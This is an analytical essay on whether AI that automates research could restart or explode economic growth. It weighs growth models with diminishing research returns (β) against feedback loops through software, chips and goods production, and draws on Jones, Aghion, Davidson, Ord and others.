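In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based one argument about the returns to greater intelligence on human evolution. A larger brain needs more food, so natural selection should stop enlarging brains once the benefit of extra tissue no longer outweighs the need for extra food. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for a few million years. Yudkowsky infers that extra brain tissue became more valuable as they grew, presumably because the brain came to use it better.

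This is evidence that more intelligence helped our ancestors survive and have children. It has little bearing on whether each new discovery is harder than the last, because our ancestors were not trying to sustain a constant rate of technological growth.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky objected to Chollet's claim that civilisation as a whole had progressed at a constant pace, pointing out that world GDP had grown exponentially. He broadly agreed that science had recently progressed at a constant pace, but he blamed this on dysfunctional human institutions and the limits of human brains, which cannot copy knowledge from one person to the next. He thought a single AI system would escape both problems.

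Yudkowsky supported the point about institutions with a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated online under four chess masters. He concluded that human minds often combine inefficiently, probably because speech carries so little information. In the idea production function, λ would then be low for people but might be higher for AI systems that communicate better. A single chess game is weak evidence for this, and AI systems working on the same problem could also duplicate each other's work.

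Yudkowsky also imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to run their experiments on ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.57, which makes it a fairly cautious guess. But it covers only the initial speed-up. Progress slows again as the faster researchers use up the easier discoveries, and the example doesn't show how quickly.

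The blogger Scott Alexander came closer to explaining how AI could keep growth going. His 2018 Slate Star Codex post *Is Science Slowing Down?* had argued that constant progress from exponentially more researchers was the usual pattern across fields. As Crawford quotes him, if gains in life expectancy had risen along with the number of medical researchers, older people would have been gaining ten years of life expectancy per decade by about 1955, and nobody would have died of old age since.

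In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), Alexander asked why growth had accelerated for most of history and then stopped accelerating. He argued that the feedback loop in Kremer's population model broke around 1960, when richer societies began having fewer children, so extra wealth no longer produced many extra researchers. AI could repair the loop, because an economy that grew richer could buy more AI researchers even if its population stayed the same.

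Thorstad draws a different lesson from the same slowdown, that rapid growth often ends. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and co-authors in which the world's population became infinite by 2026. Alexander's account has the advantage of explaining why growth slowed, and the cause he identifies would not apply to machines, but its evidence is weaker for the distant past. Crawford finds the broad pattern of acceleration convincing but warns that the older figures rest on little evidence.

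David Roodman tested the pattern more formally for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants on AI risk and other causes. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a model of accelerating growth with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the median projection, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy could be unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast. Growth since about 1970 had also been slower than his model expected, as Alexander's account would predict. The projection therefore applies only if something replaces population growth in the loop.

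Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), also for Open Philanthropy, examined whether AI could be that replacement. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year, enough to double it in less than three years. If AI can do nearly all the work that people do, the economy can reinvest its output in more AI workers, including researchers. Their discoveries raise output further, and the workforce can grow fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of research. Davidson judged that this could plausibly happen this century, though he took seriously the possibility that some essential work would be hard to automate.

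Thorstad acknowledges that Roodman and Davidson both allow for diminishing research productivity. Their predictions are also milder than the one he mainly criticises, a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity after 18. Thorstad says in a footnote that weaker economic claims deserve separate and serious consideration. One can therefore agree with him about Bostrom and still think 30% growth is possible.

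Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, presented the argument as a thought experiment in 2021. If a machine could instantly copy people, copies of good researchers would make discoveries, and the extra wealth would pay for more copies. AI that could do the same work would have the same effect. But he also thought that "we should expect further stagnation", as Crawford quotes him, because ideas get harder to find. The two views are consistent because people cannot copy themselves.

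In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to AI research itself. He expected companies to run AI systems equivalent to perhaps 100 million researchers and to make a decade of progress in algorithms within a year. He accepted that such progress gets harder, but thought the increase in research effort would far more than make up for the added difficulty.

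If research effort rose a millionfold once and then stayed constant, with no duplication and a β of 3.1, the growth rate would return to its starting level after technology had improved about 86-fold. With Yudkowsky's λ of 0.57, it would do so after only about a 13-fold improvement. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore reasonable for a large burst of progress, even if ideas get much harder to find. It is weaker for lasting acceleration, which would require effort to keep rising.

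### Where the two sides differ

Nearly all these writers accept that ideas get harder to find, and Yudkowsky even accepted much of Chollet's description of recent science. They disagree mainly about whether research effort will continue to depend on the number of people. When Chollet and Cowen (in 2023) infer the effect of AI from what additional scientists achieved, they assume that AI research would grow roughly as human research has. Alexander and Davidson assume that research effort can grow as fast as the economy can build computers, and that part of the resulting wealth will go into building more of them.

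The arguments for slow growth have a gap, because a century of data on human researchers can show that progress gets harder but not that research effort will stop growing when machines supply it. Cowen's later arguments don't have this gap because they are about obstacles outside research, in regulation, energy or people who dislike change.

The restart arguments have a different gap, because they often rest on the assumption that the returns to research are high enough for growth to accelerate. Computers can supply more researchers, but each improvement in technology must also lead to enough extra research to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. Alexander and Karnofsky explain how this feedback loop works but don't measure whether it is strong enough. Roodman's historical fit shows at most that it was strong enough when the researchers were human and the population was growing.

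Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* tries to fill this gap for AI software. It compares the pace of software progress with the growth in research effort, measured by the number of human researchers in the field. It finds that software is probably improving faster than effort is growing. If so, AI systems that took over the research might keep accelerating progress even without more computing power.

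In the US economy as a whole, by contrast, research effort has grown much faster than total factor productivity. AI research could therefore speed up quickly while the rest of the economy speeds up much less, because each percentage point of progress there takes far more additional research effort.

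## What growth theory implies when machines do the research

The idea production function gives the pace of progress for any number of researchers, but it doesn't specify where the researchers come from. They could be people, whose numbers depend on birth rates. They could be AI systems that multiply the research workforce once, or that become more numerous as technology improves. They could also be AI systems that an economy builds out of its own output, along with the machines that make everything else. The same equation produces fading growth in some of these cases and explosive growth in others.

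The calculations here mostly compare a β of 3.1, the estimate for the US economy, with a β of 0.2, the estimate for computer chips. The duplication parameter λ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

### People do all the research

With a constant number of researchers and a β above zero, growth fades but technology keeps improving without limit. If the number of researchers shrinks, technology approaches a ceiling. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, derives the ceiling for a population that falls at a steady rate:

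highest level of technology ÷ current level = (1 + β × g ÷ (λ × η))^(1/β)

Here g is the current growth rate of technology and η is the rate at which the population falls. If both are 1% a year and β is 3, technology can rise only to about 1.6 times its current level, and half of that rise takes about 50 years. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year instead, the ceiling is about 1.9 times and half of the rise takes about 85 years.

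In Romer's model, where β is zero, technology also has a ceiling when the population shrinks, because its growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, which falls toward zero. If technology initially grows 1% a year and the population shrinks 1% a year, technology levels off at about 2.7 times its current level.

A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to sustain itself. The 2019 United Nations figures that Jones uses put the rate at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. A shrinking population would not get rich by inheriting more machines per person, because machines wear out faster than populations shrink.

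Jones does not present this as a forecast. He leaves out the possibility that a shrinking population loses some of its knowledge, which would lower living standards. He also lists automation and AI among the developments that could sustain growth with fewer people.

### AI multiplies research effort once

Suppose AI permanently makes research effort ten times as large as it would otherwise have been, after which effort grows at its old rate. Growth jumps tenfold, then falls as the easier discoveries run out. It returns to its old rate once rising difficulty has cancelled the extra effort, which happens when:

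technology relative to its old path = (increase in effort)^(λ/β)

A tenfold increase in research effort therefore eventually multiplies technology by about 2.1 if β is 3.1, and by 100,000 if β is 0.2. The table shows how long this takes in an economy whose technology was growing steadily at 1% a year.

| Years after the increase | Growth, β = 3.1 | Technology relative to old path, β = 3.1 | Growth, β = 0.2 | Technology relative to old path, β = 0.2 |
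|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.5 | 8.5% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 6.6% | 8.2 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 2.0 | 5.4% | 22 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.1 | 3.8% | 126 |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 2.1 | 1.0% | 100,000 |

With a β of 3.1, the boom is mostly over within a decade or two, though people stay about twice as productive as they would have been. With a β of 0.2, growth is still almost four times its old rate after a century, so people living through that century couldn't easily tell whether the boom was temporary or permanent. The figure of 100,000 also assumes that technology can improve that much, which physical limits might prevent.

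Other one-off improvements to research have the same effect. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with both capital and research spending. In the model, more efficient research, or a larger share of savings for research, raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, which still depends on population growth.

A one-off increase in research effort doesn't remove the ceiling on technology that comes with a shrinking population either. In Jones's example with a β of 3, ten times the effort would raise the ceiling from 1.6 to about 3.1 times the current level of technology.

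### AI researchers multiply as technology improves

A more efficient AI system needs less computing power for the same work, so a company can run more copies of it on the same computers. Ord describes how recent models represent this. They set the number of researchers equal to C × A, where C is the amount of computing power and A is how efficiently AI systems use it. The idea production function then becomes:

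rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Better technology now adds researchers, which raises growth in proportion to A^λ, but it also uses up the easier discoveries, which lowers growth in proportion to A^β. If computing power stays fixed, growth explodes only when λ is greater than β.

Suppose AI research starts with technology growing at 10% a year:

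- **β = 3.1:** Growth slows. It falls to 3.2% after ten years, by which time technology has improved about 1.7 times. Each doubling of technology divides the growth rate by 4.3. With a constant number of human researchers, it would divide the growth rate by 8.6.
- **β = 1:** The two effects cancel, and technology keeps growing at 10% a year.
- **β = 0.2:** Growth explodes. Each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by about 74%. Growth reaches 50% a year after ten years, and technology becomes infinite after twelve and a half.

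The condition depends only on the ratio of λ to β, which economists can estimate from steady growth. The ratio is about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the US economy, far from 1 in both cases.

The economy-wide β is only an illustration here, because it describes total factor productivity, while A in this model is the efficiency of AI software. A better fertiliser, for example, raises total factor productivity without adding any AI researchers. A forecast of AI progress needs a β measured in AI research, which could be closer to the figure for chips than to the economy-wide figure, or close to neither.

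Ord also points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

If computing power grows too, growth can continue without exploding. When β is greater than λ, the long-run growth rate of technology is λ ÷ (β − λ) times the growth rate of computing power. With a β of 3.1, technology would grow at 2% a year as long as the computing power used for research grew at 4.2% a year. Growth would then depend on the supply of computers instead of people, and would require continued spending on computers.

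### The older loop between population and ideas

For most of history, better technology increased the number of researchers by feeding more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two claims: more people have more ideas, and in a world where population grows until food runs short, as Thomas Malthus described, better technology leads to more people instead of higher incomes. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, explains both claims simply.

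Together these ideas imply that a larger population should grow faster, roughly in proportion to its size. Kremer found that this held over most of history. He also found that among societies that had no contact with each other, those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. Jones recounts an extreme case from Kremer's paper, in which Tasmania's small, isolated population lost some of its technology over thousands of years and the even smaller population of Flinders Island died out.

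The loop has the same form as the one for AI researchers, but population can respond more strongly to technology. Suppose land accounts for a third of farm output. A 1% improvement in technology can then support 3% more people at the same income, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(3λ − β). With a β of 3.1, the two effects almost cancel and growth barely changes over time. For population growth to rise in exact proportion to population, β would have to be zero.

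Kremer's evidence therefore fits badly with a β of 3.1 for all of history. Discoveries may have been easier to make when people knew less, or the estimates of ancient populations may be too rough to settle the matter. It would be unwise to assume that either the modern β or Kremer's historical pattern holds in every period.

The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. According to Jones, fertility in high-income countries has fallen from five children per woman to fewer than two. After that, growth in research effort had to come from the remaining population growth and from temporary sources such as longer schooling.

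### Machines make goods and more machines

Machines could replace the broken link, because an economy can build more of them by saving part of its output. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones work through what happens when machines take over all the tasks in producing goods, ideas, or both.

In producing goods, adding machines normally brings diminishing returns because the number of workers does not keep up. If machines need no workers, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Suppose a machine worth $300 produces $100 of output a year, people save 20% of output, and machines lose 5% of their value a year. The savings add $20 of new machines for each $300 of old ones, or 6.7%. After wear, the stock of machines grows by 1.7% a year, and output grows at the same rate, even without new ideas.

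New ideas then raise the growth rate itself. If technology doubles, each machine produces twice as much and the stock of machines grows by 8.3% a year. After another doubling, it grows by 21.7%. Aghion and his co-authors call this a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. This doesn't require AI researchers. With a β of 3.1, a constant number of human researchers would improve technology more and more slowly, but it would keep improving, so output growth would keep rising.

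Suppose instead that people still make all the goods but machines do all the research. Output is proportional to technology, and a share of output buys research machines, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually pays for 1% more of them. This is the same feedback as with AI systems whose number rises with their efficiency. If β is below 1, output in the model therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, which Aghion and colleagues call a "Type II" explosion.

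The feedback is stronger when machines also do some of the work of making goods. If people do a share h of that work, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/h percent, because the extra output also pays for more machines to make goods. The number of machines available for research rises by the same percentage. With fully automated research, a Type II explosion therefore requires:

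β < 1 ÷ h

If h is two thirds, roughly labour's traditional share of income, β must be below 1.5. If better technology also makes each AI researcher more efficient, the limit rises to 2.5. A β of 3.1 is still too high, but it would be low enough if machines did a little over half of the work of making goods, or about 68% without the efficiency gain.

This condition assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. With a lower elasticity, the tasks that people still do would limit growth in the whole economy. Charles Jones added a note to his copy of the chapter saying that one step in the published proof is wrong, but he credits Philip Trammell with a correct proof of the result.

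If machines do everything, h is zero and growth explodes however large β is, though β affects when. With the figures above and machines that never wear out, growth in an economy on its accelerating path would become infinite in about 60 years if β is 3.1 and in about 18 years if β is 0.2.

| Who does the research | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant number of people | Fades | Fades | Fades |
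| People, with a one-off tenfold increase in effort | Technology 100,000 times higher | 10 times higher | 2.1 times higher |
| AI systems that gain efficiency, with fixed computing power | Explodes | Exponential | Slows |
| Machines, while people do two thirds of goods production | Explodes | Explodes | Slows |
| Machines, which also make all goods | Explodes | Explodes | Explodes |

### What the rising cost of ideas implies

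A positive β means that ideas are getting harder to find, so the United States kept growing at about 2% a year only because research effort kept rising. If effort had grown more slowly, economic growth would have been slower, and if machines made effort grow much faster, economic growth should speed up.

But a higher β also makes explosive growth harder to reach. If β were zero, AI researchers that multiplied as technology improved would produce explosive growth for any positive λ. With β at 3.1, they would produce a burst of progress that slows down, unless machines also took over much of the rest of the economy. The rising cost of ideas therefore supports the mechanism behind the restart reading but reduces the size of the effect.

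How much it reduces the effect is uncertain, because the limits of 1, 1.5 and 2.5 are close to plausible values of β. A large part of the answer could depend on how many inventors in the 1930s worked without a research budget, since official figures may have missed their work. If those figures missed four fifths of the research done in that decade, for example, β would be about 1.9 (or somewhat less, starting from 3.1). That is low enough for an explosion if machines do a third of goods production and AI researchers gain efficiency, but too high without the efficiency gain.

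### AI that helps researchers without replacing them

In all the explosive cases, AI can do research without people. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, assume instead that AI makes human researchers more productive. They model two kinds of research, one that improves AI and one that improves the rest of technology. Progress in each makes researchers in the other more effective.

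In the main simulation by Almeida and his co-authors, β is 3.1 for general technology and 0.4 for AI, λ is 0.8 for both, and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. General technology settles at a growth rate of 1.6% and AI at 5.2%. When they use official projections of slowing US population growth, long-run growth declines along with population growth. Growth can rise sharply during the transition, but only for about ten years. They conclude that a growth explosion is not imminent.

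Their own numbers still allow for a large effect, though. Without help from AI, general technology in this model would grow by only about 0.26% a year, so AI makes its long-run growth about six times as fast. In the year-by-year simulation of the transition, general technology is still growing by 2.6% a year at the end of the century, despite a shrinking population.

The absence of an explosion also depends on the β that Almeida and colleagues chose for AI. Growth in their model settles down only if the product of the two β values is greater than the product of the two λ values, which is 0.64. With a β of 0.4 for AI, the product of the β values is 1.24. With 0.2, the main estimate for chips, it is 0.62 and growth explodes. Bloom and his co-authors estimated both values, 0.2 for Moore's law and 0.4 for total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry. Whether the model produces an explosion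 therefore depends on which value better represents AI research.

They also report that a shrinking population would make knowledge growth negative. This conflicts with their equations, in which any positive number of researchers adds to knowledge. Growth should therefore fall towards zero, as in Jones's model.

Still, it matters whether research needs people, which is the main distinction Almeida and his co-authors draw. As long as every research project needs a person, the number of people limits long-run growth unless the feedback between technologies is very strong. They dismissed AI that could replace people entirely as science fiction, so their results are more informative about what happens if AI can't do this than about whether it will.

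### How long each round of improvement takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with each small advance immediately speeding up the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a new AI system before it can use that system to build a better one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he shows that it determines whether growth can reach an infinite value.

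If every round of improvement takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so technology stays finite however large the improvements are. For example, if the rate of change of technology, A, is A², then A reaches infinity at a finite date in continuous time. With steps of fixed length, A grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date.

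The improvements can add up to infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter and so on, each half as long as the last, add up to two years. But rounds of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on add up to an unlimited amount of time, even though they also shrink towards zero. If the rounds shrink fast enough, the improvements can stay the same size or even get smaller, as long as their total has no limit.

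In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described what could happen if AIs did the research that kept computer speeds doubling, and ran on the computers they improved. The first doubling might take two years, the second one year and the third six months. If this pattern continued, speed would be infinite after four years. But factories need time to make a new kind of chip, and training an AI system takes time too, so the doubling time would stop shrinking at some point.

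Ord therefore finds it quite plausible that AI progress would go through several stages. It would begin at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortens each round, continue at a fast exponential rate once the rounds cannot get much shorter, and eventually level off. Growth would be explosive during the acceleration, because its rate would keep rising, but it would never approach infinity.

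This objection to the restart reading is weaker than it may seem, because rapid growth does not require an infinite value. If AI only made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there, each year would bring a decade of progress, which Ord considers fast enough to be dangerous.

His analysis also limits what anyone can infer from a measured β, which describes only the range in the data. Whether growth reaches an infinite value depends on how research responds to technology at every level, including levels nobody has reached. A rise in monthly growth from 10% to 20% and then 30% would not prove that growth would become infinite, and a period of slowing growth would not rule it out.

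### Rival models of growth

Some economists don't accept that β is well above zero. In Schumpeterian models, firms profit from innovations until better ones displace them. In one group of these models, β stays at zero because a growing population spreads its researchers over more products.

Almeida and his co-authors describe two tests that support a β near zero. James Ang and Jakob Madsen's estimate, from data on 26 countries between 1870 and 2010, implies a β of about 0.02. Leonardo Klüppel and Anne Marie Knott's 2023 estimates imply a β between about −0.02 and −0.24, meaning that past discoveries make further growth slightly easier. Klüppel and Knott suggest that research productivity fell because companies have become worse at organising research and do too much of it relative to development.

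The second test also produces a λ of −0.1, which, taken literally, means that adding researchers slows research down. That is hard to reconcile with the finding by Fort and her co-authors that firms that spend more on research get more patents. The studies of chips and crops by Bloom and his co-authors are also evidence against a β of zero.

The Schumpeterian account may be more favourable to the restart reading than Jones's model is. AI adds researchers without adding people. If the number of products depends on the population, AI would raise the research effort behind each product, and if β is zero, this would permanently raise growth. The effect would disappear if firms created new products as fast as they added AI researchers.

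Competition could also slow growth. Aghion and his co-authors consider innovations that need two steps, the first done by machines and the second by people. When machines complete the first step faster, new products displace old ones sooner, so a firm earns less from paying people to do the second step. In the extreme case, another innovation follows each one immediately, so nobody profits from human research and growth tapers off.

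This result requires people to remain essential to the second step. It also assumes that private profit pays for the research, so a government that funded research could prevent some of the slowdown.

Growth could become unstable as well as slow if new ideas become very hard to find. In the model by Le Van and colleagues, some knowledge becomes obsolete each year. If knowledge rises above its normal path, new ideas can become so hard to find that discoveries no longer replace what is lost. Knowledge then falls, which makes discovery easier again, but it can fall below its normal path.

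The result is a cycle of high and low innovation. Higher output also funds more research, which can offset the difficulty and prevent the cycle. Le Van and his co-authors present their unstable examples as a theoretical stress test and do not claim any actual economy behaves this way.

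## Models that set diminishing returns against feedback

The cases above mostly treat automation as all or nothing and give all research the same β. AI will more likely take over part of the work in several fields at once, and discoveries get harder at very different speeds in different fields. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) allow for both in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by putting Bloom's estimates into a model of a whole economy. They conclude that growth could become explosive once AI has automated a surprisingly small share of tasks.

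### Four sectors and two loops

The model has three research sectors and a fourth sector that produces goods and services. Software research makes AI systems more efficient, chip research makes chips better, and general research improves technology in the rest of the economy. In each sector, AI does a share of the tasks that workers used to do, and people do the rest.

The amount of AI labour depends on how many chips there are, how good they are and how efficiently the software uses them. Doubling any one of these doubles the AI labour available.

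This creates two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI labour does software and chip research, and better software and chips provide more AI labour. In the economic loop, AI labour raises output, either by producing goods or by improving general technology, and the extra output pays for more chips.

To see how strong the loops are, suppose AI does 10% of the tasks in every sector and AI labour rises by 1%. Research effort then rises by 0.1% in each research sector. The table shows how much extra AI labour this eventually produces, using a β of 3.1 for general research, 0.2 for chips and about 1 for software.

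| Sector | β | Extra AI labour from the first 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | about 1 | 0.10% |
| Chip research | 0.2 | 0.50% |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.05% |
| Goods production | – | 0.10% |
| Total | | 0.75% |

For software and chips, the last column is the extra research effort divided by β. For general research, an extra 0.1% of effort eventually improves technology by 0.03%. The extra output also funds additional ordinary machines, so output ends up about 0.05% higher, and the number of chips rises by the same percentage.

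The first 1% therefore leads to another 0.75%, which leads to another 0.56%, and so on. These increases shrink and, including the first 1%, sum to about 4%, so the economy ends up with more AI labour but growth does not explode. If AI did 14% of the tasks instead of 10%, the first 1% would lead to another 1.05%, and each increase would be larger than the last.

### The condition for explosive growth

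Growth is explosive when the automated share of goods production, plus each research sector's automated share divided by its β, comes to more than one. General research is also divided by labour's share of output. In symbols:

f(goods) + f(software) ÷ β(software) + f(chips) ÷ β(chips) + f(general) ÷ (s × β(general)) > 1

In this formula, f is the share of tasks that AI does in each sector and s is labour's share of output. The formula sets λ to 1. With a lower λ, each β would have to be divided by λ. Estimates of s usually lie between 60% and two thirds. The results here use two thirds, and using 60% would lower some of the thresholds below by less than three percentage points.

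With the β values above, automating all of goods production adds 1 to the total, and so does automating all of software research. Chip research adds 5 and general research about 0.5. The thresholds follow directly:

| What AI automates | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research alone | 20% |
| Goods production and general research | 67% |
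| Software research alone | 100% (borderline) |
| Goods production alone | 100% (borderline) |
| General research alone | Not enough even at 100% |

At the borderline, growth is steady if nothing outside the loop changes, but something usually would. If AI did all the software research while people kept improving chips, every doubling of chip quality would double the growth rate of software, so its growth rate would keep rising without becoming infinite. Fully automated goods production leads to what Aghion and his co-authors call a "Type I" explosion for much the same reason.

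Chips matter most because their β is so low. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. With the values used here, it does five times as much as automating a task in goods production and ten times as much as automating one in general research, so they may have meant general research.

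Growth would also speed up well before it became explosive. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate. In a simpler version of the model, with only the four terms above and a steadily growing population, automating about 7% is enough. Growth in that version is between three and four times its original rate at 10% automation, and almost nine times at 12%. A small error in the automated share therefore changes the predicted growth rate very little at 3% but a great deal at 12%.

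### What the economy-wide finding contributes

The figure most often quoted in this debate is the β of 3.1 for the US economy. If AI took over all general research and nothing else, the total would be 1 ÷ (3.1 × s), or about 0.5, which is half of what an explosion requires. For general research to be enough by itself, its β would have to be below about 1.5, the same limit as in Aghion and his co-authors' model when people do two thirds of the work of making goods. If research in the 1930s was badly undercounted, β would be 1.9 and the total would be about 0.8, still below the required 1.

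In this model, the explosion comes from chips, software and the automation of goods production, not from the economy-wide finding. People who cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* as evidence that AI will restart growth are relying mostly on its section on Moore's law, since its result for the economy as a whole weighs against that conclusion.

This agrees with Trammell and Korinek's review of the theory. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

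Growth can still be fast when the total is below one. In the simplified version, with the population and the number of researchers growing by 1% a year, output grows by about 1.5% a year before any automation. If AI takes over all general research, output eventually grows by about 8% a year, because the improvements people still make to chips and software now also make all other research more productive. This growth would stop if the population stopped growing, which is a real possibility, but it could take a long time to fade because chips have such a low β.

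Someone could therefore accept that general research has a β of 3.1, deny that growth will be explosive, and still expect AI to make growth several times as fast. This position deserves more attention.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also run what they call a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, of an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years.

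By the formula, full software automation contributes 1 to the total and 5% automation elsewhere contributes about 0.32, most of it from chips. The total of 1.32 is well above the threshold of 1, but it depends heavily on the β for software, for which estimates vary. If that β were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would fall to 0.99 and there would be no singularity.

The total determines whether growth explodes, but the timing, six years rather than sixty, also depends on the initial growth rate. In a single loop where technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^0.3, growth becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (0.3 × initial growth rate) years. That is 111 years if technology starts out growing by 3% a year, but three if it starts out tripling every year.

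AI is much closer to the second case. According to the column, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Together, these trends increase effective computing power almost tenfold every year. A simulation starting from trends like these will reach any given level quickly if growth accelerates at all. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that an economy that only just crossed the threshold might take many decades to do so.

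Part of the current trend comes from companies spending a growing share of their own money and outside funding on chips. That can't continue indefinitely, because once AI spending is a large part of the economy, it can grow only about as fast as output. The six-year figure is therefore better evidence that the feedback loops could work quickly than it is for any particular date.

Korinek has apparently suggested an even shorter period. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, a University of Virginia profile by Cole (2026), reports his warning that fully automated AI research could trigger a significant growth explosion within three years. This can be consistent with the simulation, since growth would become very fast some time before it became infinite.

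### Extrapolating β

The simulation assumes that each β stays constant however advanced technology becomes. Bloom's data for general technology cover only about a threefold improvement in TFP. The chip data are much better, covering more than 21 doublings, but technology would advance beyond any finite range of data before reaching a singularity.

Ord argues that the results of these models depend largely on the form of their equations. When the rate of improvement is proportional to a fixed power of A, exponential growth requires that power to be exactly 1, and any higher power gives a singularity. Davidson's model has a sharp threshold for the same reason. A total of 0.99 leads to steady growth and 1.01 leads to infinity, although it is hard to believe that a real economy would be so sensitive.

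He adds that a model which fits only a few years could still cover most of the improvement if technology improves many thousandfold before leveling off.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, again including Halperin, explains how an explosion could end early. Some parts of AI software have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double in efficiency. AI may also be good at improving only some parts. If training a model involves two steps that each account for half the cost, making one a thousand times cheaper only roughly halves the total, and further progress depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates and then stalls.

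Both problems would show up as a rising β for software. I think AI will probably make the gains that are easiest to check automatically first, and if so, the past average of β would be a poor guide to its future value.

### Chip research and the supply of chips

The largest number in the calculation comes from transistor counts. Moore's law may be the best-measured case of technological progress, but AI companies want computing power per dollar, which has not always improved as fast as transistor counts. Bloom and his co-authors' alternative estimate of β, based on productivity in the semiconductor industry, is 0.4. The table shows how the thresholds change.

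| β for chips | Chip research alone | Software and chip research | All four sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 29% |

The argument still holds if β is 0.4, and arguably even if β is 1, because AI that did 29% of the tasks in the economy would still be far from doing all of them. But the 13% figure depends on the assumption about chips, so the two should be quoted together.

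A better chip design is also no use until someone manufactures it. In the model, the number of chips grows because people invest part of their output in them, so AI labour can double as soon as there is enough investment. But real chip factories take years to build, and data centres need electricity. Cunningham and colleagues warn that electricity, capital or economic growth more broadly may limit the growth of computing power.

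Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* treats chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops. It estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are qualitative judgements that draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, so they don't independently support that work.

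Forethought has the most confidence in the chip production loop, which depends on building physical things and so would probably be the slowest of the three. It has the least confidence in the software loop, which could accelerate with existing chips. If chip production is the slowest, the six-year simulation depends on the loop Forethought is least confident in.

### Tasks that only people can do

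The baseline model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so AI can make up for slow progress in human tasks by doing more and more of its own tasks. Each task also keeps the same share of total spending, however cheap it becomes.

Neither is very realistic, as the paper itself says. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, so that every task is essential, and AI does 20% of research tasks. At first, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 0.2%, as in the baseline. But after AI labour has grown tenfold, another 1% raises effort by only 0.02%, because the other tasks now limit research. In the formula, f would have fallen from 20% to about 2.4%, even though AI had lost no ability.

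Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Just to keep the effect of extra AI labour at its original 0.2% in this example, AI would have to do 44% of research tasks by the time AI labour had grown tenfold, and 71% by the time it had grown a hundredfold. If AI labour keeps growing at its recent pace of almost tenfold a year, AI would have to take over about a quarter of all research tasks in each of two successive years.

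The baseline requires AI to automate 13% of tasks and then stay at that level. With bottlenecks, AI has to keep automating tasks quickly until little is left for people to do. Whether that happens depends on how hard the remaining tasks are to automate, which β does not measure. Jones and Tonetti (2026) start from the same problem in their "weak links" model and reach much more cautious conclusions.

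*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also makes the speed of automation central. It notes that earlier papers on software explosions start from fully automated AI research, and it instead derives conditions from how fast automation is proceeding. Economists can observe that speed today, so this approach is easier to test than one that starts from full automation.

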